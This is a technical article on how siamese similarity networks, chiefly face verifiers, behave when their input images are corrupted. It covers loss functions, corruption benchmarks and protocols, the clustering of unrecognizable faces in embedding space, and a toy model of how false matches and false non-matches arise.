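# Robustness of siamese similarity networks to input corruption

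## What does a siamese network compute, and what counts as corrupting its input?

A siamese network is a neural network that compares two inputs. Each input passes through the same layers with the same weights and comes out as a vector, its embedding. The similarity score is a number that measures how close the two embeddings are, usually as a distance or as the cosine of the angle between them. If the embeddings are closer than a chosen value, the decision threshold, the answer is "same"; otherwise it is "different". Passport gates use siamese networks to match a traveller to a photograph, and other systems use them to check signatures or to follow an object through a video. Diagrams usually show the network as two branches that share one set of weights, so swapping the two inputs leaves the score unchanged.

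Real images are often worse than the ones in a training set. A camera may be out of focus, a file may be heavily compressed, or one image may be a photograph and the other a drawing. These differences change the embeddings, and therefore the score, even though they don't change whether the two images show the same thing.

### From signatures to faces

The name comes from signature checking. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) used a tablet that recorded the pen's position 200 times a second, even while the pen was in the air. Two subnetworks with identical weights each turned one signature of a pair into a vector. Training pushed the cosine between the two vectors towards 1 if both signatures were genuine, and towards −0.9 or −1 if one was a forgery. To check a new signature, the system used only one subnetwork and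 compared its output with a stored model of the signer. The model took up 80 bytes, which fitted on a credit card's magnetic strip. At a threshold that caught 80% of forgeries, the system accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures.

*Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005) applied the design to faces. It called two pictures of one person a genuine pair and two pictures of different people an impostor pair, terms still in use. Its harder test used 40 people who did not appear in the training data, some of them in sunglasses or scarves. With a threshold that accepted 10% of impostor pairs, the system rejected 11% of genuine pairs. Tightening the threshold to accept 5% raised the rejections to 19%, a trade-off that every threshold involves. On an easier set of faces, rejections stayed at or below 1%. The two sets also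 differ in size and variety, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to lighting and occlusion alone.

### Margins

A year later the same three researchers published the loss function that people now associate with siamese networks. The contrastive loss of Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, pulls genuine pairs together and pushes impostor pairs apart until they are a set distance, the margin m, from each other. Fonseca and Guidetti (2022), in *Similarity and Generalization*, write it without the factor of ½ in the original. For a pair at distance d, the cost is

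- d² if the pair is genuine;
- max(0, m − d)² if it is an impostor pair.

Their decision rule puts the threshold halfway: "same" if d is below m/2.

With m = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A genuine pair at distance 0.3 has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, and an impostor pair at distance 0.6 has a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. (With the ½, the losses are 0.045 and 0.08.) Both pairs are on the correct side of the threshold, but the loss is still positive because it reaches its minimum only when genuine pairs are near 0 and impostor pairs are at 1 or beyond. Corrupting an image can narrow the gap between genuine and impostor distances. If noise moves one embedding by slightly more than 0.1 in the worst direction, the impostor pair becomes a false match, whereas the genuine pair can tolerate a shift of almost 0.2.

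The impostor term is also necessary for training, because without it a network could bring the loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

The pairs labelled similar in training determine which differences the embedding ignores. Hadsell and colleagues showed this with handwritten 4s and 9s, to which they added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. In one run, they labelled each image similar only to its five nearest neighbours in pixel distance and dissimilar to all others. The network sorted the images into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they also labelled shifted copies as similar, the clusters disappeared and the network placed each image next to its copies.

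Some later losses compare three images at a time. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses triplets made up of an anchor image, a second image of the same person and an image of someone else. The loss falls to zero once the squared distance from the anchor to the image of someone else exceeds the squared distance to the matching image by a margin, here 0.2. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) gives one argument for triplets, which is that similarity depends on context. Two people count as alike in a collection of random objects but as different in a collection of portraits. Because a triplet only ranks distances, the loss does not set the threshold, and someone has to choose it after training.

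Angular-margin losses don't require training pairs. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary classifier to identify the person in each picture. One of the training sets contained about 85,000 people. The last layer holds one weight vector per person, which acts as a centre for that person's embeddings. If θ is the angle between an embedding and the correct centre, the loss uses cos(θ + m) instead of cos θ, with m = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The loss therefore becomes small only when the embedding lies well inside the correct person's region. After training, the researchers discarded the last layer and kept the 512-number embedding, which also works for people outside the training set.

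A verifier trained this way is siamese only in use, when two images go through the same weights and a threshold turns the result into an answer. The practice is widespread and not new. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes ArcFace as widely applied and reuses features from a recognition model for verification. Schroff and colleagues report that the makers of DeepFace, a face system from 2014, trained a classifier on more than four thousand identities and also tried a siamese version. For the study of corruption, this comparison step matters more than the training history.

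### The alternative: merge the images first

A network can also compare two images without computing an embedding for either. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2015), in *Learning to Compare Image Patches via Convolutional Neural Networks*, stacked two greyscale patches as the two channels of one image and fed that to a single network. At a threshold that accepted 95% of true matches, this network also accepted an average of 5.63% of non-matching pairs, compared with 10.07% for a siamese network with a learned comparison on top. The siamese network's figure rose to 13.45% when they replaced the learned comparison with Euclidean distance, for which they had not trained the network.

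Merging the images also outperformed a siamese baseline in a recent comparison, though by a smaller margin. *One-Shot Identification with different neural network approaches* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) reports 98.4% accuracy for merged images against 96.4% for the baseline on photographs of industrial anodes, and 88.6% against 87.3% on a small set of faces. The networks and datasets were small, and a siamese network built from a different kind of layer outperformed both methods on the faces.

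Siamese networks remain in use because they need less computation than merged-input networks. Comparing 1,000 new images with 1,000 stored ones takes a million passes through a merged-input network. A siamese network needs 2,000 passes, or 1,000 if the stored embeddings already exist, plus a million fast distance calculations. Because it embeds each image separately, noise in one image corrupts only that image's embedding, and the two embeddings are not combined until the final comparison. In a merged-input network, the noise mixes with the clean image from the first layer on.

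### How the task differs from classification

The probe is the image a system has to check, and the gallery is the set of stored reference images. In verification, the probe comes with a claimed identity, and the system compares it only with that person's references. In identification, there is no claimed identity, and LeCun's slides (2006) describe the task as an exhaustive search for the most similar person in the gallery. Galleries can be very large. MegaFace, one of the benchmarks Deng and colleagues used, sets probes from 530 people against a million gallery images.

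A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes and has been trained on examples of each, but a face verifier mostly compares images of people who were not in its training data. Schroff and colleagues tested theirs on about a million images of such people, and Chopra and colleagues also kept their test subjects out of the training set. Because the network has never learned what a given traveller looks like, in good light or in fog, it has to rely on whatever tolerance to corruption it acquired from other people's faces.

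Because a siamese network compares two inputs, corruption can be one-sided, as when a blurry surveillance frame is compared with a sharp passport photograph, or two-sided, as when both pictures come from the same bad camera. This distinction does not arise for a classifier, which takes one input at a time. Two-sided corruption is not necessarily worse for every kind of error, because two blurry images of different people may come to resemble each other.

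Siamese systems usually apply one distance threshold to everyone, as FaceNet does. The early systems of Bromley and colleagues and Chopra and colleagues instead fitted a normal distribution to each person's stored vectors and judged a new sample against it. With a single threshold, some people's photographs vary so much that the distances between them are already close to the threshold, and a moderate blur could be enough to get these people rejected while others pass. The threshold can produce false non-matches for genuine pairs and false matches for impostor pairs, and a corruption may raise the rate of one while lowering the other.

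### Corruption, attack and label noise

An input corruption is a change to the image that doesn't alter the correct answer and isn't designed to fool the network. The usual examples are noise, blur, fog and compression, which researchers often add artificially at increasing strengths, following the ImageNet-C benchmark.

An adversarial attack also alters the image and leaves the correct answer unchanged, but the attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular network, such as a faint pattern that moves one face's embedding towards another's. Attack tests therefore measure performance near the worst case, while corruption tests cover conditions that arise without an opponent. Good results on blur are no evidence of safety against an attacker. A skilled signature forgery is neither a corruption nor an adversarial attack, because the forger produces a new signature. Paired with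 a real one, it makes a difficult impostor pair.

Label noise means that some labels in the training data are wrong, while the images are intact. The terminology can be confusing because some work on label noise also uses the word "corruption". The full title of Fonseca and Guidetti's paper is "From Noise to Corruption", and *Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data* (2020) distinguishes "pairing corruption" from "labeling corruption". Both papers are about wrong labels, not damaged images.

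Siamese training data can be mislabeled in two ways, and Fonseca and Guidetti studied the difference. Someone may mislabel an image before it is paired, or mislabel a pair directly. If a handwritten 4 is labeled 9, it counts as "same" with all the 9s and "different" from all the other 4s. These pair labels are wrong but consistent, because they still sort the images into groups.

A wrong pair label can make the labels inconsistent with any grouping of the examples into classes. For two 4s and a 9, the correct labels are "same" for the two 4s and "different" for each 4 paired with the 9. If the label for the second 4 and the 9 is flipped to "same", then the first 4 should also be the same as the 9, because sameness is transitive, but that pair is still labeled "different". No arrangement of the three embeddings brings the contrastive loss to zero for all three pairs, because if both "same"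 pairs have distance 0, the "different" pair must have distance 0 too.

The two faults also differ in how they spread. A wrong image label mostly causes genuine pairs to be labelled as impostors, because a random new label rarely matches the partner's. The formulas in *Theoretical Guarantees of Deep Embedding Losses Under Label Noise* (2018) imply that if 10% of images in a ten-class set carry a wrong label, about 19% of genuine pairs get the wrong pair label but only about 2% of impostor pairs do. *Class2Simi* (2020) points out that a pair label can be right even when both image labels are wrong, and gives an example in which half the image labels are wrong but only a quarter of the pair labels are.

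For a fair comparison of the faults, Fonseca and Guidetti fixed the share of wrong pairs at 10% in most experiments and varied how densely the pairs linked the images. With sparse links, contradictory triangles are rare, and the source of the errors made little difference. With dense links, large networks did worse on test data after pair-label noise than after image-label noise, and pair-label noise kept them from fitting their training data completely, however many parameters they had. They estimate the remaining training error as P(1 − P) / (2(n − 1)), where P is the share of wrong pairs and n is the number of classes. For P = 10%, that is 4.5% with two classes and 0.5% with ten, and their measurements on small pictures of clothing supported the formula. Small and medium-sized networks tended to do worse after image-label noise. A mislabelled image is wrong in every pair it enters, so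 the network can fit it only by moving it away from its true class, and a small network also moves correctly labelled neighbours when it does this.

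## How are the test pairs corrupted?

Most corruption tests of siamese networks adapt a recipe written for classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 object classes, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways. They called the result ImageNet-C. Its corruptions fall into four families:

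- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the damage within a level. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noisy" image also has a little compression damage.

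ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich first write that networks should not be trained on these corruptions, but in their protocol they only call such training "discouraged" and ask researchers to state whether they did it. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. They also supply one extra corruption per family for further experiments, and later benchmarks often add these four to the original 15.

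### Formulas and strengths

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) specify how they degraded face photographs. In the table, x is a pixel value between 0 and 255, and "clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 255 become 255.

| Corruption | What replaces x | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | clip(x + n), where n is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ from 20 to 200 |
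| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0 with probability p/2, 255 with probability p/2, otherwise x | p from 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur | a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, with weights proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) at distance r | σ from 2 to 20 |
| Brightness | clip(b·x) | b from 1.5 to 9 |
| Contrast | m + k(x − m), where m is the middle of the range | k from 0.03 to 0.79 |
| JPEG compression | no formula per pixel; see below | quality from 40 down to 1 |

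The far ends of these ranges are extreme. With b = 9, every value above 28 turns into 255. With k = 0.03, the range from black to white shrinks to fewer than eight brightness steps.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q, giving q·round(F/q). Lower quality settings use larger steps, so more of the fine patterns round to zero. At quality 1, each block is reduced to its average colour, which Grm and colleagues liken to shrinking the image by a factor of eight.

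They also blacked out regions around the eyes, nose and mouth. They made 100 degraded versions of their test images across all settings, including 25 with salt-and-pepper noise.

Corruptions with the same name can differ widely in strength. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a face benchmark with 20 corruptions, many of them from a public software library, each applied at five levels. Its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1 and 0.38 at level 5, on a scale where white is 1. That is about 20 to 97 on the 0–255 scale, so the level labelled extreme is less than half as strong as the maximum Grm and colleagues used. The paper gives salt-and-pepper densities of 0.01% to 0.5%. These are probably fractions with a stray percent sign, meaning 1% to 50% of pixels, because the same networks cope better with impulse noise, a similar corruption, at densities of 3% to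 27%.

In both of these studies, the "contrast" corruption lowers contrast as severity increases, whereas *LCMem* (2025), a study of detecting memorised images, multiplies contrast by up to 2. The strongest blur in *LCMem* has a nominal σ of 6, but the filter is only 9 pixels wide and cuts off most of the bell curve, leaving an effective σ of about 2.5. Grm and colleagues widen the filter as σ increases, so theirs would be 25 pixels wide at the same nominal σ.

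### One image or both?

For classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct label on a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. If g(x₁, x₂) is a siamese network's answer for a pair, a tester can apply the corruption c in three ways:

- g(c(x₁), x₂) corrupts one image;
- g(c(x₁), c(x₂)) corrupts both in the same way;
- g(c(x₁), c′(x₂)) corrupts each in its own way, as when two cameras have different faults.

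Random corruptions change the pixels of each image differently, even when both images in a pair are corrupted "the same way." Two images with equal amounts of Gaussian noise have different noise patterns, and two foggy images have different fog patterns.

Grm and colleagues corrupted only the probe image in each pair, so any change in accuracy can be attributed to the corruption of that image. *LCMem* also corrupts only one image, the second in each pair.

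Which side is corrupted matters more when the system searches a gallery. *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification* (Chen, Wang and Zheng, 2021) studied the task of finding a pedestrian again in pictures from other cameras. It tested each network with a corrupted probe, a corrupted gallery and both. Corrupting the probe shifts one embedding, which changes its distance to every gallery image. Corrupting the gallery shifts each stored embedding separately, so one picture of the right person may stay almost intact while another becomes unrecognisable. This fits the paper's finding that probe corruption mostly harms the top-ranked answer, while gallery corruption mostly harms retrieval of the pictures of a person that are hardest to match.

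In the main version of the test, each corrupted image gets one of 20 corruption types and one of five severities, both chosen at random. When both images in a pair are corrupted, they therefore share a type in only one in 20 cases, and both type and severity in one in 100. Because the two corruptions nearly always differ, the results are weak evidence about pairs of pictures from the same bad camera. A separate experiment comes closer to that case by applying one corruption type at a time to probe and gallery.

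Some pairs also combine images from colour and infrared cameras. Chen and colleagues corrupted only the colour images in these pairs. *Fusion for Visual-Infrared Person ReID in Real-World Surveillance Using Corrupted Multimodal Data* (2023) extends the 20 corruptions to infrared, since weather and occlusion can affect both. It provides separate test sets for cameras mounted together, which are exposed to the same fog, and cameras mounted apart, which may not be.

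*OODFace* does not state, in either its main text or its appendix, whether one or both images of a pair are corrupted. Kang and colleagues describe aligning an entire dataset and then applying the corruptions, which suggests that both are. Even at matching noise strengths, their accuracies therefore can't be compared directly with those of Grm and colleagues, who corrupted only one image of each pair.

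### Every setting in turn, or a random draw?

Kang and colleagues tested each of 20 corruptions at all five levels on the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of face photographs from the web, for a total of 600,000 comparisons per network. The results show which corruptions reduce performance and at what strength. Testing every combination becomes impractical if the two images in a pair can be corrupted differently, because 100 settings per image give 10,000 combinations.

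Another reason Chen and colleagues drew one random corruption per image was to keep the gallery at its original size. Market-1501, one of their datasets, has a gallery of 19,732 images, and adding all 100 corrupted versions of each would produce almost two million. A bigger gallery contains more wrong images that can outrank the right one, so the score would fall partly because of gallery size. Because a single draw might happen to be easy or hard, they averaged the results of ten runs, or three for MSMT17, their largest dataset for ordinary colour-to-colour matching. They also reported results by type and by severity, because the average doesn't show which corruption caused the errors.

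Keeping the pairs fixed also helps. *LCMem* uses identical pairs for all methods, corruptions and strengths. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) scores every genuine pair but samples at most five million impostor pairs from a much larger pool, about 64 million for one of its two datasets. It uses a fixed random seed so that each compression setting is tested on the same sample. Otherwise, part of the difference between two settings could come from one sample containing more lookalikes.

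### Before or after alignment?

Before a photograph reaches a face network, a detector usually locates the face and landmarks such as the eyes, and software then rotates and crops the picture to put the landmarks in standard positions. A tester can corrupt either the original photograph or the finished crop.

Kang and colleagues aligned the clean photographs with a common detector, MTCNN, and then corrupted the crops, so their 19 open-source networks always received a well-centred face. The three commercial services had to find the face in the corrupted image themselves, and they often returned "No face detected". Tencent's service did so for about 49% of the images with Gaussian noise. Comparing the two groups is unfair to the services, because only they could fail at detecting a face.

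Aligning the faces before corrupting them is sensible for studying embeddings, because only the damage to the face changes. But it overstates how well the network would perform at a working passport gate, where the camera adds the noise before any software runs. The detector may then miss the face altogether, or misplace the eyes and give the network a crop that is tilted or off-centre as well as noisy. The crop affects the scores even without corruption. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition accuracy, warns that its decision thresholds don't carry over to a different detector or crop size.

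Whether the corruption is added before or after resizing also changes how severe it is. Suppose a face is 448 pixels wide in the photograph and the software shrinks it to a 112-pixel crop by averaging. Each new pixel combines 16 old ones, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. Noise with σ = 80 in the photograph becomes noise with σ = 20 in the crop, ignoring clipping. The width of a blur in pixels also falls to a quarter. A severity setting is hard to interpret unless the study gives the image size and says when the corruption was added.

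### Generated changes of style and appearance

Researchers use generative models for changes that no simple formula can make, such as turning a photograph into a pencil sketch or making a face look older. Style transfer gives one image the colours and textures of another. Kang and colleagues used a related method for makeup, and other generative tools for age, expression, head pose, fringes and glasses. The age tool finds an internal code from which a face generator can reproduce the photograph, fine-tunes the generator to improve the match, and then shifts the code to make the face look older or younger.

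Each change has five levels. For age, a higher level means more years added or removed. The makeup levels are five styles, from "Japanese" to "smoky eyes", and the accessory levels are combinations of fringes with clear or reflective glasses. Because the makeup and accessory levels are not degrees of one thing, it is meaningful to average results over them but not to plot a curve from level 1 to level 5.

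Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, allow smoother control. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, trained a small set of extra weights for each combination of an object class and a change, such as "dog" and "heavy snow". During generation they add these to the model's own weights:

θ* = θ + s · θ_change

At s = 0 the image is unchanged, and a larger s gives more snow. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the model sets the layout, so that the object keeps its position and shape. The published test set has six kinds of weather or airborne dust and eight styles, including cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy.

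The edit can change the right answer. At a high s, a "dog in heavy snow" may no longer contain a recognisable dog, and the generator's mistake is then counted as the classifier's. Dünkel and colleagues filter such images with four checks, two comparing the image with a text description and two comparing it with the unedited version. They discard an image if it fails at least two checks. On images labelled by hand, the filter caught 88% of the bad ones and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based only on text caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good images, many of them hard cases that a robustness test needs.

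Siamese networks face a stricter version of this problem, because an edited face has to remain the same person, whereas an edited dog only has to remain a dog. If the edit changes the person's identity, a genuine pair becomes an impostor pair but keeps its old label, and a network that correctly answers "different" is marked wrong. Impostor pairs are mostly unaffected, because the two faces usually still belong to different people after the edit. Identity drift therefore mainly inflates false non-matches. Filtering it out with a face verifier risks circularity, since the verifier may share the weaknesses of the networks under test. Dünkel and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by excluding models trained on ImageNet from their filter.

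To show that their edits are realistic, Kang and colleagues compared four networks on artificially aged faces and on real age differences from another dataset, AgeDB. Accuracy was 96.1% to 96.6% on the edited faces and 94% to 97% on the real ones. This is weak support, because similar averages on different photographs can't show that an edit preserved anyone's identity. The two tests appear to use different people and photographs, since the figures for edited faces are identical to those in the paper's main LFW results. All eight real-world figures are also multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests only about 200 pairs.

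AdaFace, one of the strongest networks, is 99.8% accurate on the clean pairs and between 96.5% and 96.8% accurate on eight edits as different as ageing, rejuvenation, opening the mouth and turning the head. The loss is so uniform that it may come from something the edits share, such as a generator that reproduces the face imperfectly. Testing on faces that were reconstructed but not otherwise edited would separate this loss from the effect of age or expression.

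### Severity on a human scale

Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness differ in difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust their scores for this by dividing each network's errors by those of an older network. The same setting can also affect two photographs in opposite ways, since brightening makes a dark photograph clearer but washes out one that is already bright.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure severity on the image itself. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original x survives in the corrupted version x′. Their severity is

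Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′)),

which runs from 0 for an undamaged image to 1 for one that has lost everything. They draw corruption settings at random, compute Δ for each resulting image, and work out a network's accuracy at each value of Δ. A smooth curve through these points, constrained never to rise, shows how accuracy declines. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale, with every degree of damage counting equally.

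On this scale, ImageNet-C has large gaps. For the nine corruptions that Shen and colleagues checked, its five levels cover from 33% of the range (motion and glass blur) to 59% (brightness). Almost none of its Gaussian noise images have Δ below 0.5, so it barely tests mild noise. These gaps can reverse a ranking. Of two related networks, the one with the higher accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise had the lower average over the full scale.

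For the human comparison, 7,718 people recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, which suggests that Δ measures similar corruptions on a comparable scale for people. The networks' results depended more on the kind of corruption, and most networks did better against uniform noise than against Gaussian noise.

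VIF compares an image with its original position by position, so Shen and colleagues limit the scale to pixel-level corruptions and exclude geometric changes such as rotation. VIF would probably also handle changes of style poorly, because a good pencil portrait differs from the photograph almost everywhere and could score as heavily damaged. Their participants named objects, and telling a dog from a car takes less detail than telling two similar faces apart, so a blur that leaves the first task easy may make the second impossible. A human scale for siamese networks would require people to judge pairs, with one image corrupted in some trials and both in others.

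## What happens to the embeddings when an image is corrupted?

Corruption changes a siamese network's answer only if it moves an embedding far enough, and in a direction that affects the score. The triangle inequality limits how much a movement of a given length can do. If z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of two clean images, and z₁′ is the first embedding after corruption, then

|d(z₁′, z₂) − d(z₁, z₂)| ≤ d(z₁′, z₁).

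Corrupting one image changes the distance between the pair's embeddings by no more than that image's embedding moves, and corrupting both changes it by no more than the sum of the two movements. The genuine pair in the contrastive-loss example has a distance of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, so the pair can't be misclassified as a non-match until the movements add up to at least 0.2.

The triangle inequality holds for Euclidean distances and for angles, but not for the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) that many face-recognition papers use. For example, with three vectors at 0°, 60° and 120°, neighbours are 0.5 apart in cosine distance, but the outer two are 1.5 apart, which is more than the sum of 1. For embeddings scaled to length 1, d² = 2 − 2cos converts a cosine into a Euclidean distance, which satisfies the inequality.

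The bound describes the worst case, in which the embedding moves straight away from its partner. If it moves by 0.2 at a right angle instead, the distance grows only from 0.3 to √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. It would have to move by 0.4 in that direction to reach the threshold. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so random drift has to be about twice as large as in the worst case to flip this pair.

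How far an embedding moves is an imperfect guide to the effect of that movement. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) measured how far corruption moved the embeddings of road scenes in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and how much it changed a hazard score computed from them. The two changes were fairly strongly correlated for JPEG compression and downsampling, but only moderately for motion blur, which flipped the most decisions.

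*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) also used CLIP. At severity level 5, the embeddings of clean and corrupted versions of the same bird photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, which the paper interprets as a largely preserved direction. Yet the accuracy of classifiers built on these embeddings fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. Whether 0.73 is high depends on how similar the embeddings of different birds are when the images are uncorrupted.

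Face networks place different people farther apart. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) report that, for four networks that use cosine distance, the average distance between different people in LFW is 0.993 to 0.996, so their embeddings are almost exactly at right angles. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports that, on a set that includes faces in profile, ArcFace similarity averages 0.49 for pairs of the same person (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.08 for pairs of different people (standard deviation 0.12).

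Mild corruption has little effect on the embeddings. In *TransFIRA+* (2026), light blur left how recognizable faces were to ArcFace essentially unchanged, while moderate and heavy blur reduced it sharply. Leroy and colleagues made small edits to generated faces and compared the directions in which neighbouring embeddings moved. Changes in contrast and illumination moved them in the most disordered directions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network has learned to ignore these changes. Changes in head angle and age moved neighbouring embeddings in more similar directions.

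### Unrecognizable faces gather in one place

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that the embeddings of different people's unrecognizable faces gather in a single cluster, far from the people they belong to. They do not scatter along the boundaries between similar-looking people, as one might expect.

The team took 10,000 faces from the DeepGlint training set and corrupted 10% of them, each with a randomly chosen blur, loss of resolution, rotation, distortion or occlusion. An algorithm then grouped all the embeddings by distance. The unrecognizable faces formed one group, more than a hundred times larger than any other. Surprisingly, this group included different people with different kinds of corruption. Its size is partly due to the design, because the team chose 10% so that such a group would outnumber any one person's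 images.

The same thing happened with naturally poor images from WIDER FACE, a face detection dataset. Across three datasets, the average cosine distance within the cluster was between 0.32 and 0.43, similar to the distance between two photographs of one person. The cluster's centre was also nearly the same in each dataset, with the other two less than 0.05 from the DeepGlint centre. Similar clusters appeared in networks with other loss functions, training sets and depths.

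Visual resemblance can't fully explain this, since a blurred face and a half-covered one look quite different. The team notes that in ordinary photo collections, blurred images form one cluster and dark images another. They conjecture that a common cluster is typical of tasks with very fine distinctions, and they found similar clusters among pedestrians and items of clothing. *HOLE* (2025) fits this conjecture. It corrupted photographs of ten kinds of object, and each class broke into fragments. The number of groups rose from 33 to 128 under the strongest Gaussian noise, but images of different classes seldom shared a group. However, *HOLE* also used a different network and grouping method, and many of its corrupted objects were probably still recognizable.

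### A recognizability score

If unrecognizable faces share a location, the distance from it can serve as a warning. Deng, Xiong and colleagues define the recognizability score of an embedding z as

e = 1 − cos(z, c),

where c is the centre of the cluster. In their examples, faces that score below 0.6 are hard to identify even for people. Their system answers "unsure" if either image in a pair scores below 0.60, a cut-off they chose on a separate dataset. For the benchmark, they counted every "unsure" as "different".

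At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, this rule reduced the false non-match rate on single images by 58%, from 45.4% to 18.9%. Pairs of unrecognizable strangers can have very high similarity scores, and without the rule the threshold has to be strict enough to reject them. The rule itself judges more pairs "different", but it allows a more lenient threshold at the same false match rate, which accepts many more genuine pairs.

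The gain depends on refitting the threshold, because at a fixed threshold the rule can only lower the false match rate and raise the false non-match rate. The gain is also smaller at a less strict operating point. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, false non-matches fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%.

The score also helps when a system averages the embeddings of several images of the same person. Weighting each embedding by its squared score reduces the influence of bad frames. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the paper's results table shows the false non-match rate falling from 12.6% to 9.3%, a 26% reduction, although the abstract gives 24%. For a stronger network, the rate fell less, from 5.9% to 5.3%.

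Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) later argued, in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, that some faces near the cluster still carry useful information. They measured how far the faces in TinyFace, a set of very small images, lie from the cluster's centre, and found that the distances had two peaks, one of them close to the cluster. Their recognizability index multiplies a face's distance from the cluster by a ratio, its distance to the nearest wrong person's centre divided by its distance to the right person's. A face far from the cluster can therefore still score poorly because it resembles someone else.

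### A toy model of the shared direction

A toy model shows how one common destination can produce both kinds of error. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no real network follows it exactly. Every clean image has an embedding z of length 1, and corruption mixes z with a vector u, also of length 1, that is the same for everyone:

z′ = ((1 − a)z + au) / ‖(1 − a)z + au‖.

The weight a runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for an image that has lost all trace of the person. Suppose also that all clean embeddings of different people are at right angles to each other and to u. The length in the denominator is then √((1 − a)² + a²), which gives two similarities:

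- a clean image and its own corrupted copy: (1 − a) / √((1 − a)² + a²);
- two strangers, both corrupted: a² / ((1 − a)² + a²).

At a = 2/3, the squared length is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. The strangers' similarity rises from 0 to (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8, while the similarity between one person's clean and corrupted images falls from 1 to about 0.45. The table's last column shows a more realistic genuine pair, two different photographs with a similarity of 0.5 when both are clean.

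| Weight a | Clean image and its corrupted copy | Two strangers, both corrupted | Two photographs of one person, both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Suppose the threshold is a similarity of 0.3. If only one photograph is corrupted, with a = 2/3, the similarity between two photographs of the same person drops from 0.5 to about 0.22, which produces a false non-match. If both photographs are corrupted in the same way, the same-person pair scores 0.9 and is accepted, but a pair of strangers scores 0.8 and is also accepted, which is a false match. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 would separate the two pairs again, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, and real scores vary by more than that.

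If two non-matching images have perpendicular embeddings, corrupting one image leaves their similarity at zero. Real non-matching images sometimes have slightly similar embeddings by chance, and in the model, corrupting one image multiplies this similarity by the same factor of 0.45. Corrupting only one image should therefore make false matches rarer.

### How well does the toy model fit?

In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) took one good photograph of each person in LFW, applied increasing amounts of blur, occlusion or noise, and used a real network to measure the similarity between images. For all three types of corruption, the similarity between an original and its degraded copy fell to about 0, while the similarity between degraded images of different people approached 1. The same pattern appeared without artificial corruption in IJB-A, a harder dataset. The least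 similar pairs of images of the same person mostly combined a good image with a bad one, and the most similar pairs of images of different people consisted of two bad images.

Shi and Jain also ask whether an embedding's movement could be limited enough that genuine pairs always stay closer than impostor pairs. They consider this unrealistic for unrestricted images. The network gives two identical pictures the same embedding even if neither contains a face, so a distance of zero does not prove that two images show the same person. The triangle inequality still holds in such cases, but the movements are too large for it to rule anything out.

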